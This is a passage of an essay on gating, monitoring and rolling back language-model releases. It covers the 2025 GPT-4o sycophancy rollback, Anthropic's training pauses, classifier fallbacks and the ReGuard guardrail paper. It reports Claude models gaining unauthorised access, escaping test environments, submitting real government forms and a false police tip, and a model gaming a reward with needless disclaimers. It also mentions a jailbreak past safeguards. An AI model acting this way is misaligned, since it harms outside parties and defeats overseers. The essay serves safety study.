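| Expiry | After 12 months, two failures in a row or any breach caused by a retrained version |

Testing against the margin of 0.03 percentage points may require more data than one district produces in two weeks. If so, the company could retrain every three months and test for longer, which would also give bad versions fewer chances to pass. If engineers want to add a new input or let the policy control more kinds of equipment, the plan doesn't apply, and the new version starts again in shadow mode.

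## Applying the method to language models and AI agents

A large language model is also a learned policy. It selects text one piece at a time, using rules learned from documents, human ratings and rewards. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, that turn its text into actions on other computers. A company that offers such a model can still choose indicators, declare margins and prepare a fallback, but each step is harder than in a cooling plant.

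No single measure covers the quality of a language model's work, because the same model may correct a program for one user and advise another on a divorce. Companies therefore rely on test questions and user ratings as proxies.

Serious harm can be rare and come to light late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computers during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, and nobody noticed until August at the earliest. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The monitor's acceptance test would require about 3 million harm-free runs, all reliably checked, to show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs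 in fewer than one run in a million.

Some of an agent's actions are irreversible. Restoring an earlier model doesn't recall an e-mail that the agent has already sent, so a monitor often has to intervene before a tool call runs.

Choosing a fallback is also difficult, because no hand-written rule can answer arbitrary questions. The only capable substitute is usually an older or weaker language model, which may share the faults of the model it replaces. For a language model, the neutral state is refusing the request, which is safe only if doing nothing is safe.

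### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of the incident.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains in more detail that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

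Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. Results from offline tests, which use prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers, employees who spend hours talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not explicitly mention sycophancy.

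OpenAI's release process had no indicator for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published principles discourage such behaviour. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it used thumbs ratings, which were also part of the training reward. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing would do well on both. The testers' impressions were more independent of the reward, but OpenAI went with the positive user results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

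| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The release begins |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that the behaviour is unacceptable, and late that night they change the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | The full rollback begins |
| Tuesday 29 April | The earlier version is back for free users, with paying users to follow that day |

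The last row comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. In the meantime, the changed instructions reduced much of the harm.

Staff monitored the new version over the weekend while all users had access to it. Holding the release at 5% would have exposed far fewer people, but the A/B test had already shown that a small trial could look good when nobody measured sycophancy.

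OpenAI then changed its release procedure. Problems such as deception, made-up facts and an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even if the only evidence is an indirect measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It did not publish a numerical limit for any of the problems that can block a release.

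Such a limit is feasible for sycophancy. Suppose the current version endorses a bad plan in 8% of test conversations, and the company allows an increase of up to 2 percentage points. With 1,000 separate conversations per version, the uncertainty in the difference is about ±2.4 points, so an update that was no worse would fail a non-inferiority test more often than not. With 5,700 per version, the uncertainty falls to about ±1 point, and such an update would nearly always pass. Software can generate that many conversations quickly, but it is harder to judge whether each answer is sycophantic and whether the invented conversations resemble real ones.

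### Pauses and rollbacks in 2026

AI companies can also roll back a model during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Engineers returned to an earlier saved copy and changed the training tasks, which could otherwise have taught the model the same habits again.

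In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments (the tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning) for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as rewards a model could earn by cheating. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

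The unauthorised access described above also led Anthropic to halt all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing transcripts. It had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Before resuming the evaluations, it added a monitor that detects attempts to escape the environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused reinforcement learning in the riskier environments. Most of it resumed after several weeks, but some of those environments were still closed at the end of August.

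Releases have also become more gradual. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic have given models to selected partners first, slowed some releases or paused some training. In the cases Anthropic describes, people stopped the work after seeing alarming examples, and the company does not attribute any of these stops to a numerical limit.

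### Two fallbacks at Anthropic

Anthropic has also described a fallback for a model in public use and another for its own tests.

| | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Internal evaluations, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A classifier flags a request | Staff find unintended actions on real websites |
| Fallback | A weaker model answers | Evaluations run without live internet access |
| Main cost | Harmless requests get the weaker model | Some evaluations end or move offline |
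| Numerical limit declared beforehand | None stated | None reported |

#### A weaker model for some requests

Claude Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and Anthropic informs the user.

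Engineers trust a hand-written cooling rule because it is simple. Opus 4.8 is a complex model, but its advantage as a fallback for Fable 5 is that it is less able to help an attacker. It also gives the user a useful answer instead of a refusal. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 with this fallback scored only four points more than Opus 4.8 alone on a combined index of many tests. A biologist loses more from the fallback, because at launch most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker model.

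Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is a measured rate, not a limit, and the announcement sets no maximum for false alarms or missed attacks. The company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, but it is a wider trigger for blocking, not an allowance for performance to worsen.

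When misuse is rare, a wide trigger mostly catches innocent people. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 99% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 99 harmful ones and about 30,000 harmless ones, or roughly 300 false alarms for each harmful request caught. Refusing every flagged request would be hard to defend, but giving a slightly weaker answer may be acceptable.

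Even with the fallback, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 completely. Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards to make it identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests.

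Anthropic investigated and found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company takes this as evidence that the technique had exposed no special danger. It also means Opus 4.8 was no less capable than Fable 5 at that task, so a company that relies on a weaker fallback model needs to test it on the tasks it is supposed to be worse at.

#### No live internet for internal tests

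Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites (some belonging to US government agencies), or got around access limits. Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal.

In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police department called the delay unacceptable.

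An action limit has to be enforced in the browser software, which can block the submission whatever the model does. Adding a line to the instructions would not have been enough, because a model may fail to follow it. Search Engine Journal reports that in another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 submitted the form several times despite instructions to stop before the final submission.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The reported condition includes no numerical threshold, such as a maximum rate of missed actions. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every reported case in tests, but engineers already knew about those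 cases.

The cut-off also makes it harder to learn how models behave on the live internet, where customers use them. Tests on a copied website can replace part of that evidence if the copy works. Search Engine Journal describes one run in which a research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

### A guardrail that predicts harm and offers an alternative

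A cut-off or a refusal stops an agent before it completes its task, and stopping can itself do harm. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) presents ReGuard, a guardrail that combines a monitor with a fallback, as Simplex does. In ReGuard, though, both parts are learned, and they are trained together in a simulator on the eventual outcomes of actions rather than on whether the actions look dangerous.

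The method needs a number for how far a situation is from failure. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation is then

V = max over policies (min over time of the distance to failure)

V is the closest the agent would come to failure if it acted as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The monitor estimates V for each proposed action, and the fallback takes over when the estimate is zero or less.

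One of the paper's shopping examples shows how predicting harm differs from measuring it. The cart holds seven items, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only five items before checkout. The first two columns are for an unprotected agent, and the third is calculated from the prices of the items left.

| Item removed | Cart total | Lowest total still possible at checkout |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | $469.89 | $31.46 |
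| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

The third removal made failure certain by a margin of 99 cents, even though the cart total was still falling. A monitor that checked the budget only at checkout would have detected the problem two steps too late.

During training, the software learns to recognise such points by passing bad outcomes back to earlier steps. The target for each estimate is

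(1 − γ)m + γ × min(m, q)

where m is the distance to failure after the action, q is the best estimate for the step after that, and γ is a number just below 1. If a car is 4 metres clear of an obstacle, q is −1 and γ is 0.9, the target is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.5. The monitor therefore learns to reject the action even though the car has not yet hit anything.

#### Results in three simulations

Pandya and colleagues tested the guardrail on driving, shopping and advising a driver. In the driving simulation, the software received only a text description of the road and chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table gives results for several guardrails.

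| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgement of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard has only about a billion parameters, so specialised training on outcomes clearly helped. The general models in the comparison are old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model with time to reason might do much better.

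The researchers then used ReGuard to protect three different driving agents, and it gave the highest success rate with each of them, without retraining. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, an existing monitor, that they had trained for driving and that could only stop the car. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, because the simulation ended before a crash, but its success rate was no higher than with no guardrail. Adding a separately trained recovery policy hardly helped. The monitor looked only one step ahead, so by the time it handed over control, recovery was often no longer possible. This is a good argument for designing the monitor around what the fallback can do, so that it hands over control while the car is still in the recoverable region.

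ReGuard's monitor overestimated the fallback's ability to recover. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which the fallback failed to recover.

In the shopping simulation, ReGuard and GPT-4o each stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts, and the best untrained small model did so for five. A difference of two carts could easily be due to chance.

In the third simulation, the ReGuard guardrail gave spoken-style advice to a driver played by another language model. Advice raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver obeyed only advice that seemed urgent. But ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so it only had to word the advice persuasively, not work out the manoeuvre. It also intervened in 62% to 72% of steps, which real drivers might not tolerate.

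Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, and that each guardrail covers one fixed definition of safety. Budgets and driving have natural measures of distance to failure, but nobody has an equally good measure for a conversation in which a model slowly encourages a user to stop taking medication.

### The dispute over numerical thresholds

The main argument for numerical thresholds is that they force a decision before anyone has seen the results or has a launch date to meet. In April 2025, OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against good user ratings only when the update was ready to launch. The suspension of Fable 5 shows the same problem between organisations. Anthropic points out that the industry has no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, so developers don't know which jailbreaks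 to fix first and governments don't know when to act.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company is drafting a score with four parts: how much ability a method gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it covers, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The published outline does not include a rule for combining them. An average, like other combined scores, could hide a serious problem, such as a devastating method that only one group knows, so the ability gained probably needs its own limit.

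The argument against thresholds is that they draw attention to what is easy to count. OpenAI had plenty of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but no measure of its testers' unease, and it gave the ratings more weight. It concluded that staff should be critical of metrics that conflict with hands-on testing. False alarms from the Fable 5 classifiers are similarly easy to count, because users complain when harmless requests go to the weaker model, but a successful attack may not appear in the company's figures. A target for false alarms alone would push engineers to loosen the classifiers.

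This is a strong objection to relying only on numbers, but not to deciding in advance. A company can declare beforehand what happens when people are uneasy. For example, if three of twelve testers object independently, the release waits until somebody has turned their complaint into a test. A margin works for sycophancy much as it does for dropped calls, because software can sample thousands of conversations. For unauthorised access to other people's computers, the sensible limit is a single confirmed case.

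A rule that delays an update when testers object would sometimes hold back a good update over a matter of taste. GPT-4o's testers complained mainly about tone and style, which a manager could also have dismissed as taste. The rule should therefore name someone outside the product team who can lift the delay, and require that person to give a written reason.
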